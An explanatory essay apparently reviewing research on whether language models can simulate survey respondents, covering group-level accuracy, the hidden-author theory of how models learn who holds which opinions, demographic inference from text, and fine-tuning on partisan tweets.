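In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, published a test of digital twins, which are simulated counterparts of real people. According to *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), the twins estimated overall public opinion poorly, and the errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

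The result for Black adults is consistent with GPT-3's success in predicting Black respondents' votes, because those voters were so united that a model could predict their votes correctly while capturing little about their other opinions. The result for Republicans fits older findings. An earlier Pew Research Center summary of the research listed difficulty with Republican views as a known weakness, along with stereotyping and a tendency to understate disagreement.

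Pew isn't a neutral party, because its work depends on interviewing people and it states that speaking to the public is essential to measuring opinion. Verasight isn't neutral either, because it sells surveys of real people. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026), which Verasight published, puts the error at about 4 points on often-asked political questions and about 10 points on average for subgroups. However, university researchers have found similar problems, so a commercial interest in human surveys is unlikely to explain them.

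### Less accurate than the survey average

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values, and the groups differed by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than a baseline that assigned every group the survey's average answer. Because that baseline ignores differences between groups, a model that captured even a little of those differences might be expected to beat it.

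But a model can do worse than this baseline for two reasons. Suppose a survey has equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates, and 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates support a policy. The overall average is 50%, which is off by 10 points for each group. The table shows two models that do worse.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates | Gap | Error for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 60% | 40% | 20 | – |
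| Survey average for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 | 10 |
| Model A | 75% | 55% | 20 | 15 |
| Model B | 45% | 55% | −10 | 15 |

Model A predicts the difference between the groups exactly but overestimates overall support for the policy. Model B predicts the difference in the wrong direction. The average is also a demanding baseline because it is known only after running the survey, while the models had to estimate both the overall level and the differences.

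Ratto's other results suggest that the models often got the differences between groups wrong. They made the differences too small on some topics and too large on others, and rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Different models also sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Noise in the surveys may partly explain this. If a survey reached only 50 members of a small minority, its estimate of the share who hold an opinion could be off by more than 10 points either way, so even a perfect simulation could look inaccurate. Noise is a less likely explanation for people with less education or lower incomes, or for the Republicans in Pew's test, because these are not small groups in a national survey.

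### Circumstances and attitudes

How well models match real groups also depends on the type of question. *Necessary for What?* (2026) compared eleven language models with a reference model trained on survey respondents' answers. The language models preserved many of the differences between groups in people's circumstances, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes. According to the study, this is because circumstances follow closely from income, age and education, whereas attitudes vary widely within every group. A model given a label such as "retired" or "low income" can therefore predict how someone lives much better than what they think.

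One of its examples is a question about whether American ancestry is important for being truly American. In six of the eleven models, simulated respondents of Mexican origin were less likely than those of English origin to consider it important. The real respondents showed the opposite pattern. The reference model recovered fewer of the differences in attitudes than in circumstances, but it did not reverse any of these differences. The survey data therefore contained enough information to get the direction right, so the language models' mistake must have come from somewhere else. The study suggests that it came from associations the models learned from text.

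Ratto's findings do not fully fit this division. The models in that study erased group differences in access to services and other parts of lived experience, which sound like circumstances. This may be because some circumstances are harder to infer from a demographic label than others. For example, a model can use someone's age to infer that they are probably retired more easily than to infer how long they waited to see a doctor.

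### Do the simulated people resemble real people?

All of these comparisons take one question at a time. Kumagae and Kaneko instead compared whole respondents, using the measure described earlier, which they call the respondent coverage gap. The distance between two respondents is their average difference across the 100 questions. If 95% of the real respondents have a simulated neighbour within a distance of 0.36, and 95% have another real person within 0.30, the coverage gap is 0.36 ÷ 0.30 = 1.2, where higher scores are worse.

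Kumagae and Kaneko made these comparisons within groups that shared up to eight characteristics, such as women in their thirties. Each model simulated 100 members of a group. It answered one question at a time, and the prompt included up to three of the same simulated person's earlier answers. The real respondents came from the American part of the World Values Survey (WVS) and from the 2024 ANES. As a check, the researchers replaced the simulated respondents with a second set of real people, and the average score was 1.00 on both surveys.

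| Source of the simulated respondents | WVS | WVS, shares corrected | ANES | ANES, shares corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
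| Independent draws | 1.16 | – | 1.25 | – |
| Two types of respondent | 1.11 | – | 1.14 | – |
| Correlated draws | 1.04 | – | 1.09 | – |

The last three rows are simple statistical programs. The first draws each answer independently, using the group's real shares. The second assumes the group contains two types of people, each with its own shares. The third also copies the correlations between pairs of questions. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted all three to the same respondents they used for scoring, so these rows show what is possible with full access to a group's answers. Building any of these programs requires a survey of the group, so the comparison does not mean that they could replace a language model where no survey exists.

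The columns with corrected shares help explain how a program that draws each answer independently could beat all six models in the main test, even though it has no information about which answers go together. For these columns, the researchers changed as many simulated answers as necessary to make the shares on each question match those of the real group. All six models then scored better than the independent draws, so their original deficit came from getting the shares on individual questions wrong. Their advantage after the correction probably came from information about which opinions tend to occur in the same person. That information was limited, since even a program based on only two types of people did better.

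To find out how the models failed, Kumagae and Kaneko reversed the measure by finding the real respondent nearest to each simulated one. If the reversed score is below 1 and the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated people cluster around common types and leave unusual people without a counterpart. Gemma, Gemini and Llama showed this pattern on both surveys, with reversed scores between 0.72 and 0.94. The other three models had reversed scores of about 1 on the WVS but 1.14 to 1.21 on the ANES, where some of their simulated people had combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent in the comparison.

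Larger models did not solve the problem. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger versions of two of the models, scored slightly better than the independent draws on the ANES but worse than the other two programs. Their simulated people also clustered more around common types. Letting a model reason longer before answering also increased this clustering. Every model improved on both surveys when the prompt included all of a simulated person's earlier answers instead of at most three. This suggests that part of the failure comes from the usual way of running these simulations, which shows the model little of what the same person has already said.

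Simulating more people improves the models' scores only slowly. Three of the models generated 10,000 respondents for each comparison with 100 real people and still scored between 1.09 and 1.13, while the independent draws reached 1.00. If the trend continued, these models would need at least half a million simulated people per group to reach 1.00.

Some existing tests cannot detect this kind of failure. Shuffling the answers to a question among the members of one group does not affect the correlation measure that Williams and colleagues used, because it leaves the group's average unchanged. On the WVS, the independent draws scored 0.994 out of 1, almost the same as the 0.995 that Kumagae and Kaneko found when they compared two halves of the real sample.

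*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) examined the links between opinions by comparing 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. One measure was the share of the variation in answers that a single dimension, such as a left–right scale, can explain. As the title indicates, the simulated respondents' beliefs did not fit together the way real people's do.

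### Outside the United States

Most of this research uses American surveys, and Americans write a large share of the English text online, so success with American groups may not carry over to other countries. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, on the 2,012 people who answered the World Values Survey in Singapore. The model simulated each person 30 times, answering eight questions about immigration and 19 about whether various kinds of behaviour are justifiable. It estimated the population's average answers moderately accurately, despite the lack of variation mentioned earlier.

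The researchers also mapped the answers, placing two close together if the same people tended to give both. They made one map from the real respondents and another from the simulated ones, then overlaid them to measure how far they differed, and found that the two had little in common. A model can therefore be roughly right about how many Singaporeans hold each view but wrong about which views go together.

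The study compared two ways of asking the questions. In the slow method, the model answered a few questions per call and started afresh each time. In the fast method, it answered the whole questionnaire in one call. The fast method took 3 seconds per simulated person instead of 20 and was at least as accurate. A model that answers everything in one call can take its earlier answers into account, so this result agrees with what Kumagae and Kaneko found when they put more earlier answers in the prompt. Both methods had the same basic weaknesses.

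Accuracy also differed between groups in Singapore. The Singapore study cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who found that simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Chinese people are the majority in Singapore and Malays are a minority, so this resembles the pattern Ratto found in North America.

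Results from Korea were much worse. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated Korean citizens with a survey on eight questions. The average error for a demographic group was 29 percentage points, and no group's average was below 21. On six of the questions, the simulation put at least one group near 0% or 100%, while the real groups were far more divided.

In the same study, the simulation did about as well as chance at predicting the direction of differences between groups. Out of 110 comparisons, it matched the survey's direction in 49 and reversed it in 51, and the other 10 were ties. In 71 of the comparisons, the real groups differed by 5 points or less, so sampling error could have decided the direction in the survey. But in the 39 comparisons with larger differences, the simulation matched the direction 14 times and reversed it 19 times. These numbers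 are too small to show that it systematically reversed differences, but they give no sign that it could predict their direction.

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) reports that models matched Chileans' answers to questions about trust with an accuracy above 0.90, and that the match was closest for people aged 45 to 59. This suggests that models do not always perform as poorly outside the United States as they did in Korea. However, high accuracy is easier to achieve when most people give the same answer, as with the votes of Black Americans, so the result does not show that the models could tell Chileans with different views apart.

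### When there is no questionnaire

A survey question sets the topic and usually lists the possible answers. *DOCKET* (2026) tested language models on a task with less guidance. When American government agencies propose a rule, they must invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. The study compared comments written by the models with real comments from different kinds of groups.

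Telling a model which group to speak for did very little to make it raise that group's concerns. Real commenters concentrated on a few parts of a proposed rule, whereas the models spread their points almost evenly over all of it. The models agreed most with government and industry, whose comments use the same formal language as theirs. *DOCKET* suggests that a group label may have more effect in surveys because the training text contains more realistic examples of how the group responds in them, but it does not test this directly. It is also possible that models know roughly how a group would answer a given question, but not which questions its members care about.

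### The pattern an explanation must fit

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that many of the successes and failures have the same cause. Simulated respondents give answers much closer to what their profiles would predict than real people with those profiles do. In the extreme case, every simulated member of a group gives the group's most common answer. The table shows what would happen in that case to two pairs of groups, each pair 20 points apart.

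| Real support in the two groups | Real gap | Simulated support | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 | 100% and 0% | 100 |
| 80% and 60% | 20 | 100% and 100% | 0 |

In the first row, the model correctly identifies the more supportive group but greatly exaggerates the difference. In the second row, the difference disappears. The same tendency can exaggerate differences on one topic and shrink them on another, as Ratto observed. It would also produce the near-universal answers in Pew's test and the lack of variation in Singapore. Real models are rarely this extreme, but a milder form of the tendency would distort results in the same ways.

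This account does not explain all of the errors. A model that always gave a group's most common answer could enlarge or remove a difference between two groups, but on a question with two answers it could not reverse the difference. The reversals in Korea, and for Americans of Mexican and English origin, mean that the models were wrong about what at least one of the groups thinks. The account also does not explain why some models simulated people with combinations of answers that real respondents did not give.

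Models misrepresent low-income people, racial minorities and Republicans, groups with little in common politically, so a lean to the left cannot be the only cause. Different models also sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question, so some of the errors must come from differences between the models, such as in the selection of their training text or in their post-training.

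## How could predicting text teach a model who holds which opinions?

Most pretraining text is not labeled with the writer's age, party or religion. The leading explanation of how models still learn which groups hold which opinions is that the next word depends partly on who is writing, so a model predicts better if it uses clues about the writer.

Suppose one post begins "Y'all know I've hunted since I was six, and this new gun law is", and another begins "As a children's doctor in Boston, I think this new gun law is". The two writers probably have different views, so a model will predict the next word less accurately if it gives both posts the same probabilities. Over billions of posts, it can learn which ways of writing tend to go with which opinions, without being told anything about hunters or doctors.

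### The hidden author

The writer in this theory is a hidden author, whom the model never observes and must in effect guess at. If z stands for the kind of author, the probability of the next word is:

p(next | text) = Σ p(z | text) × p(next | text, z)

The sum runs over all kinds of author. In each term, the first factor is the probability that an author of kind z wrote the text so far, and the second is the probability that such an author would continue with a particular word. Silicon sampling uses a weighted sum of the same form, but takes its weights from a survey instead of from clues in the text.

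The formula follows from the basic rules of probability and holds for any way of dividing authors into kinds. A perfect predictor's output would satisfy it however the predictor worked inside, so the formula does not prove that a language model keeps a list of author types, estimates the probability of each and adds up the results. A network that stored many direct associations, such as between "y'all" and certain views on guns, could produce the same probabilities.

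Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes writing as a process in which a person with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something, then finds words for it. A model is trained only on the words. Andreas argues that, in predicting them, models sometimes form rough and partial representations of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions, which then influence what the models write. For example, very few people believe that swedes (the vegetable) are sentient, but if a text starts to give evidence that they are, predicting the rest requires some idea of what else its author would believe.

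To demonstrate this, Andreas wrote a program that generated an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. A small network, of an older type than today's language models, learned to predict the articles without any information about who wrote them. When it generated its own articles, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second and 36% only with the third, much like the original mix. Andreas also trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to identify the kind of author from the network's internal activity. The probe was 98% accurate when given the network's state at the fifth token. Starting the network in the average state for the first kind of author made it produce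 that author's statements 89% of the time.

Prediction alone can therefore lead a network to keep track of a hidden author, at least when authors come in three distinct types and never depart from their beliefs. Real communities overlap, and Andreas acknowledges that real models infer authors' states less cleanly. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas also describes, Radford and colleagues trained a network on real text, 82 million Amazon reviews, without showing it the star ratings. One unit predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at an extreme value made the network write praise or complaints. However, a writer's income or religion may leave hardly any trace in a text, whereas a reviewer's attitude shows in most of the review.

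According to *janus simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the pseudonymous writer janus calls GPT a simulator because it works out how a text would continue, much as the laws of physics determine how events unfold. In one of janus's stories, a user asked GPT a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a very intelligent AI would answer it and got a good one. The first answer wasn't GPT's best attempt, because the two prompts led it to continue different kinds of text. A backstory works similarly, by changing whose text the model is continuing.

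*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a language model in a dialogue to a player in a game of 20 questions. A human player chooses an object at the start, but a model can answer without choosing one, since each answer only rules out some of the possible objects. Similarly, a dialogue begins with many possible characters, and each new line rules some of them out. The paper does not claim that the model explicitly represents these characters. A later theory, the persona selection model, applies similar reasoning to chat assistants.

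If this is right, a simulated person's earlier answers are also clues about the hidden author. Someone who has just supported stricter gun laws is more likely to support a carbon tax. Without those answers, the model in effect samples a different person for each question. This could be why Kumagae and Kaneko got better results when the prompt included more earlier answers.

### A worked example

Suppose communities A and B write equally often, and 70% of A and 30% of B support a policy. A phrase occurs in 4% of A's posts and 1% of B's. Among 1,000 posts from each community, 40 from A and 10 from B contain the phrase, so a post with the phrase comes from A with probability 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. A model that had learned this correctly would predict a 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% chance that the post's author supports the policy. If the phrase were instead four times as common in B, it would predict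 38%.

The real gap between the communities is 40 points, but the model predicts a gap of 24. The smaller gap is correct given the evidence, because one phrase isn't enough to establish which community the writer belongs to. In general, if one community uses a phrase r times as often as the other, the predicted gap is the real one multiplied by (r − 1) ÷ (r + 1). If the phrase is twice as common in one community, the predicted gap is a third of the real one, and if it is 19 times as common, the predicted gap is 90% of the real one.

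If a post contains two such phrases, and they occur independently within each community, the odds that it comes from A rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and the predictions become about 67.6% and 32.4%. The second phrase adds less than the first, which moved the prediction from 50% to 62%. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) found in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* that the effects of several demographic cues on real models' recommendations do not simply add up either, although the formula is only one possible reason.

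So far, all the text comes from members of the two communities. Suppose outsiders also write about them, and put support at 95% in A and 5% in B. If the model gives the outsiders' text the same weight as the members' text, it predicts support of (62% + 95%) ÷ 2 = 78.5% in A and (38% + 5%) ÷ 2 = 21.5% in B.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Prediction from one phrase | 62% | 38% | 24 |
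| Prediction from two independent phrases | 67.6% | 32.4% | 35 |
| One phrase, with equal weight on outsiders' text | 78.5% | 21.5% | 57 |

The same process can therefore make a model show groups as more alike than they are (compression) or more different than they are (exaggeration). That matches the mixed results of tests on recent models, but it also makes the theory easy to fit to any result after the fact. To test the theory, researchers need to know which text a model learned from and how strong the clues in that text are.

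A correct answer can be misleading too. If outsiders' text had a weight of about 24% in this example, the two errors would cancel and the model would predict exactly 70% and 30%, matching both communities, although it could not reliably tell their members apart and had partly relied on a caricature.

### Five kinds of text that link groups to opinions

A model could learn which groups hold which opinions from several kinds of text, and the kind it learned from should affect when it can simulate a group's opinions successfully.

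| Kind of text | Example | Should work well for | Should work badly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | "As a retired teacher, I think…" | Traits people often mention when giving an opinion | Traits people seldom mention, such as income |
| Indirect signs | Names, dialect, hobbies | Groups that write distinctively, even if the prompt never names them | Groups whose writing resembles everyone else's |
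| Site or forum | A post on a hunting forum | Communities that have their own forums | Groups scattered across general sites |
| Published polls | "58% of women support the bill" | Questions that pollsters often ask, about groups they often report | New questions, small groups and links between answers |
| Outsiders' descriptions | "Hunters all hate this law" | Groups whose reputation is accurate | Groups that others write about more than they write themselves |

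The first three kinds come from members of the group. Polls also record what members think, but a model can memorize a poll result without learning anything about how members talk or argue. Outsiders' descriptions may not reflect members' opinions at all.

Many of the models' successes fit more than one row of the table. For example, Americans often state their party when they discuss politics, pollsters nearly always report results by party, and people often comment on the other party. Aher and colleagues' observation that political opinions and demographics are strongly correlated in internet text is compatible with all five explanations. Testing the explanations against each other requires cases where they lead to different predictions, such as a question that members of a group discuss often but pollsters have never asked. Researchers have run separate experiments on the recall of polls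 and on outsiders' descriptions. For the other kinds of text, much of the evidence comes from studies that were not about simulating surveys.

### Facts about groups in simple word statistics

Even very simple programs can learn facts about groups from text. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. It cannot process a sentence or take a backstory into account.

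Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, used embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. For each of 50 occupations, they compared its average similarity to female words, such as "she" and "daughter", with its average similarity to male words, such as "he" and "son":

association = (similarity to female words − similarity to male words) ÷ spread of the similarities

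They then compared this score with official American figures. The score's correlation with the percentage of women in each occupation was 0.90. For 50 first names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Jamie, its correlation with the percentage of women among people with each name in census records was 0.84. No one had supplied either set of figures as a table to train the embeddings, although the web text could have included some of the statistics.

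The same embeddings also reflected prejudice. They placed European American names closer to pleasant words and African American names closer to unpleasant ones, a similar bias to the one psychologists have found in people's reaction times. The embeddings don't separate accurate associations from prejudiced ones, since both come from which words people use together.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, found a weaker link with reality than the earlier study, which used different text and a different measure. In embeddings trained on Google News, the percentage of women in an occupation accounted for 46% of the variation in how strongly the occupation's word was associated with women, a correlation of about 0.68. They also compared books and other texts from each decade of the 20th century, and found that occupation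 words moved closer to female words between the 1950s and the 1990s, as more women took those jobs.

They then tested whether the embeddings followed reality or people's beliefs about it. Online workers had rated how stereotypically male or female each of the same occupations was. Taken each alone, these ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding scores, and the real percentages accounted for 41%. When a statistical model included both, the ratings still predicted the scores, but the real percentages added nothing detectable.

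This is early evidence that a model of text learns what people believe about a group at least as readily as it learns the facts. The facts may also have had an effect, since stereotypes about jobs are closely related to the real percentages, and the two are hard to separate with a limited number of occupations. Beliefs about a group's opinions also have more room to be wrong than beliefs about jobs, because anyone can see that most nurses are women, but opinions are less visible to outsiders.

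### Can language models tell who is writing?

The first factor in the formula, p(z | text), requires a model to infer things about an author from their writing. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a privacy paper, tested this directly. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction, and GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is known for this manoeuvre.

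Staab and colleagues gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess up to eight facts about each user: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. Larger models did better. In Meta's Llama 2 family, accuracy rose from 51% with 7 billion parameters to 66% with 70 billion.

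These figures do not apply to Reddit users in general. The researchers took comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal facts, and wrote the correct answers themselves after reading the comments. They dropped any answer they were not at least "quite certain" of. GPT-4 was therefore scored on whether it matched conclusions that careful human readers had already drawn from the text, sometimes with the help of a search engine or the forum's name.

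In another test, the researchers ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that removed places, names, dates, ages and other identifying details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the facts they had rated easiest to infer, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, of which there were few. So GPT-4 relied heavily on what people had said about themselves, but could also use local phrases and other indirect signs that the tool left in place.

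That study did not cover politics, but *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats. One set of texts came from 3,511 users of Debate.org, where users could list their party. Another came from about 2,000 Reddit users who had posted well-received comments in a forum for conservatives or one for Democrats. The researchers left out the comments from those two forums, then separated the political texts from those on general topics such as music, health and cars.

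They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a party's members that the model identifies with the share of its guesses for that party that are correct. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here. GPT-4o scored as follows on texts about general topics.

| | One text | All of a user's texts, counting the guesses the model was most confident about |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.62 | 0.69 |
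| Reddit | 0.61 | 0.80 |

A single non-political text is a weak clue to its author's community. In the worked example, a model that could identify the community only 60% of the time would shrink the 40-point gap to 8 points, and one that could do so 80% of the time would shrink it to 24. The improvement from combining texts fits the hidden-author theory and suggests why a backstory with several facts should work better than one with a single fact.

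On Debate.org, GPT-4o was better at identifying a writer's party from texts about religion (a score of 0.74) and science (0.70) than from texts about sport, music, fashion and films. It was most confident about texts with words such as "abortion" and "climate", but also "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". Democrats and Republicans used "minimum wage" about equally often, yet texts that contained it were among the easier ones to classify, so GPT-4o must have used what the writer said about it and not just counted words. The models still did well when Lee and colleagues removed texts that a separate program judged to be political. But people who list their party on a debating site or post in a partisan forum are probably easier to identify than the average voter.

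More recent work has automated the process and extended it to other sites. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested models that could look up an account on X and infer its owner's age, gender, politics and social class. The system in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) extracted an average of 86 personal attributes per Reddit user. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent that could search the internet to identify individual Hacker News users from their pseudonymous posts.

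All of these studies asked a model to work out who wrote a text. For the theory to hold, the model must also use this information without being asked and know what that kind of person thinks. A model could recognise that a writer is a Republican without knowing what Republicans think about zoning.

### Different signs of the same group

If a model inferred the same hidden author from names, dialect and explicit labels, each cue should change its output in the same way, and stronger cues should change it more. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts in which simulated users asked three models for medical, legal or salary advice. The prompts indicated the user's race or gender through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. For race, the researchers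 also rewrote some prompts in African American Vernacular English.

They measured how far each sign shifted the model's answer to each prompt, then correlated the shifts from different signs. The shifts caused by different lists of Black or white names correlated at about 0.99, although the lists had few names in common. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and explicit labels, but only about 0.49 between dialect and the other signs.

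The kind of sign used to indicate a user's race affected the models' answers more than the race itself. The shifts in answers had a correlation of about 0.98 when the same kind of sign indicated a Black user in one prompt and a white user in another, but about 0.66 when different kinds of sign indicated the same race. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least one sign made the answers more favourable to Black users and another made them less favourable.

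Part of the reason is that some signs barely suggested a race to the models. GPT-5.2 identified 99% of the users with an explicit Black label as Black, but only 9% to 36% of those with a typical Black name, depending on the list of names, and fewer than 2% of those with an earlier conversation by a Black user. The race a model inferred usually predicted its answers better than the race the researchers had tried to convey, as one would expect if the model were responding to its own estimate of the author.

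But one model, OLMo 2, does not fit that account. It never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's. Dialect must therefore have affected the answers in some way other than through inferred race. The reading level of the prompt also predicted the answers for every task and model.

These results are evidence against the simple theory that the model assigns each writer to one of a few demographic groups, but they do not rule out that it infers a more detailed author. Dialect can indicate region, class and formality as well as race, and a name can indicate class and age. The test was also indirect, because the models gave advice to a user rather than writing as that user, and the correct advice did not depend on race or gender. Still, a researcher who simulates Black Americans with a label may get different answers from one who uses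 names or dialect.

### The site as a clue

Readers can infer a lot about an author from the site where a text appears, and sometimes they have no other clue. Staab and colleagues labelled facts about authors, 51 of which the human readers could infer only from the name of the forum, such as one for residents of Houston. GPT-4 still inferred many of those facts without seeing the names.

Pretraining usually leaves out a document's web address, so the model has to infer the source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the site, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. On a set of ten question-answering and reasoning tests, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well as one trained without site names on 50% more text. Replacing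 the site names with meaningless codes worked too, so the benefit came mainly from marking which documents came from the same site.

The site names could also steer the finished model. It scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Adding invented addresses that suited each test raised this model's average score by 0.5 points, but raised the score of an ordinary model, trained without addresses, by only 0.1. Putting a web address in a prompt may therefore be a poor way to simulate a community with an ordinary model, even one trained on a lot of text from that site.

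Leaving out a document's source during training may make a model better at inferring it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages in which each document had a hidden type. Models trained without labels for the type were better at inferring it from short prompts than models trained with labels, but the difference disappeared with longer prompts. Inferring the type from the text is less useful for prediction when a label already gives it, so this result supports the idea that models learn to infer information that is hidden from them. However, the hidden types were rules for generating strings of symbols and had nothing to do with opinions.

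### Who writes online text

A model can learn a group's opinions from its members only if they write, and people differ greatly in where and how much they do. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) surveyed 5,022 American adults and found that about 40% of those with a college degree used Reddit, compared with 15% of those with no education beyond high school. Reddit users were also more likely to be young, male and Democratic. On X, the partisan mix had changed: 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats used the site, compared with 20% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats two years earlier. The mix of authors in a model's training text can therefore depend on when the text was collected. These figures include people who only read the sites.

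Among those who do write, a few write most of the text. Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active 10% of American Twitter users wrote 80% of all tweets by Americans. Pew's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* found that in the summer of 2021 the most active 25% produced 97% of tweets, and a typical user in the other 75% posted nothing in an average month. Political text is even more concentrated. In another Pew analysis, reported by Courthouse News, 6% of users wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics.

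The same pattern appears outside Twitter and the United States. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million people posted on Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform, between 2008 and 2020. The most active 10% of commenters wrote half of the comments, while the least active 50% wrote 15%. Participation was most unequal on political news and became sharply more unequal during presidential elections. Frequent commenters were also more hostile, so a model trained on such text would learn disproportionately from hostile people.

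In the worked example, the prediction also depends on how much each community writes. Suppose that A writes four times as much as B. A phrase that is four times as common in B's posts is then equally likely to come from either community, so the model predicts 50% support instead of B's real 30%, an error of 20 points. For a phrase that is four times as common in A's posts, it predicts 67.6%, which is 2.4 points below A's real 70%. The larger error for the community that writes less could contribute to the poor results for people with less education, who are scarcer on sites such as Reddit. A clear label in the backstory should help a lot, since hardly anyone in A would claim to belong to B.

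A label does not help if the members who write most differ from the rest. Suppose that 10% of a group write 80% of its posts, and that 80% of them support a policy, compared with 50% of the other members. Support in the group is 53%, but 74% of the posts come from supporters. A model trained on these posts could identify the group perfectly and still overestimate its support by 21 points. A representative set of backstories cannot correct this error, because it comes from who posts within the group.

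The size of the error depends on how much the active members differ from the others. Pew Research Center found only modest differences in many attitudes between people who tweeted often and those who did not. If support were 55% among the active members and 50% among the others, the error in this example would be 3.5 points. In the 2021 data, frequent and infrequent tweeters were also fairly similar apart from age, but 44% of the frequent tweeters were under 30, compared with 20% of the rest.

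But those comparisons covered only people who used Twitter, and most Americans do not. They also leave out who used the site to express opinions. In the 2021 data, 77% of frequent tweeters did, compared with 29% of other users. People with no firm view on a subject have little reason to write about it, but surveys still record them as unsure or in the middle. So even a model that predicted online text perfectly could underestimate how many members of a group are undecided.

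## Does changing the training text change the opinions?

Internet text contains clues about who holds which opinions. To test whether language models learn opinions from those clues, researchers can take one model, train separate copies of it further on the writing of different communities, and ask every copy the same questions. This further training, called fine-tuning, uses far less text than pretraining. If the copies differ only in their training text, that text must have caused any consistent difference in their answers.

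### Tweets by Republicans and Democrats

In *CommunityLM* (2022), Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They trained one on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and the other on the same number by Democrats. Users counted as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. The tweets ended on 10 April 2020, the day the ANES began surveying 3,080 Americans, so the training data could not have included the survey's results.

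The survey asked people to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100. For each of the 30 items, both models completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a separate program scored each completion as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers predicted that the party whose model was more positive would give the higher ratings. The table shows the best result for each method.

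| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the Democrats | 70.0% |
| Original GPT-2, with a party label in the prompt | 77.3% |
| GPT-2 design trained only on the tweets | 90.7% |
| GPT-3 Curie, with a party label in the prompt | 93.3% |
| Scoring the real tweets that mention each name | 93.3% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 97.3% |

The model trained only on the tweets provides the clearest evidence, because any difference between its Republican and Democratic versions must have come from what the two groups wrote. The fine-tuned model did better, probably because pretraining had already given it information about the public figures.

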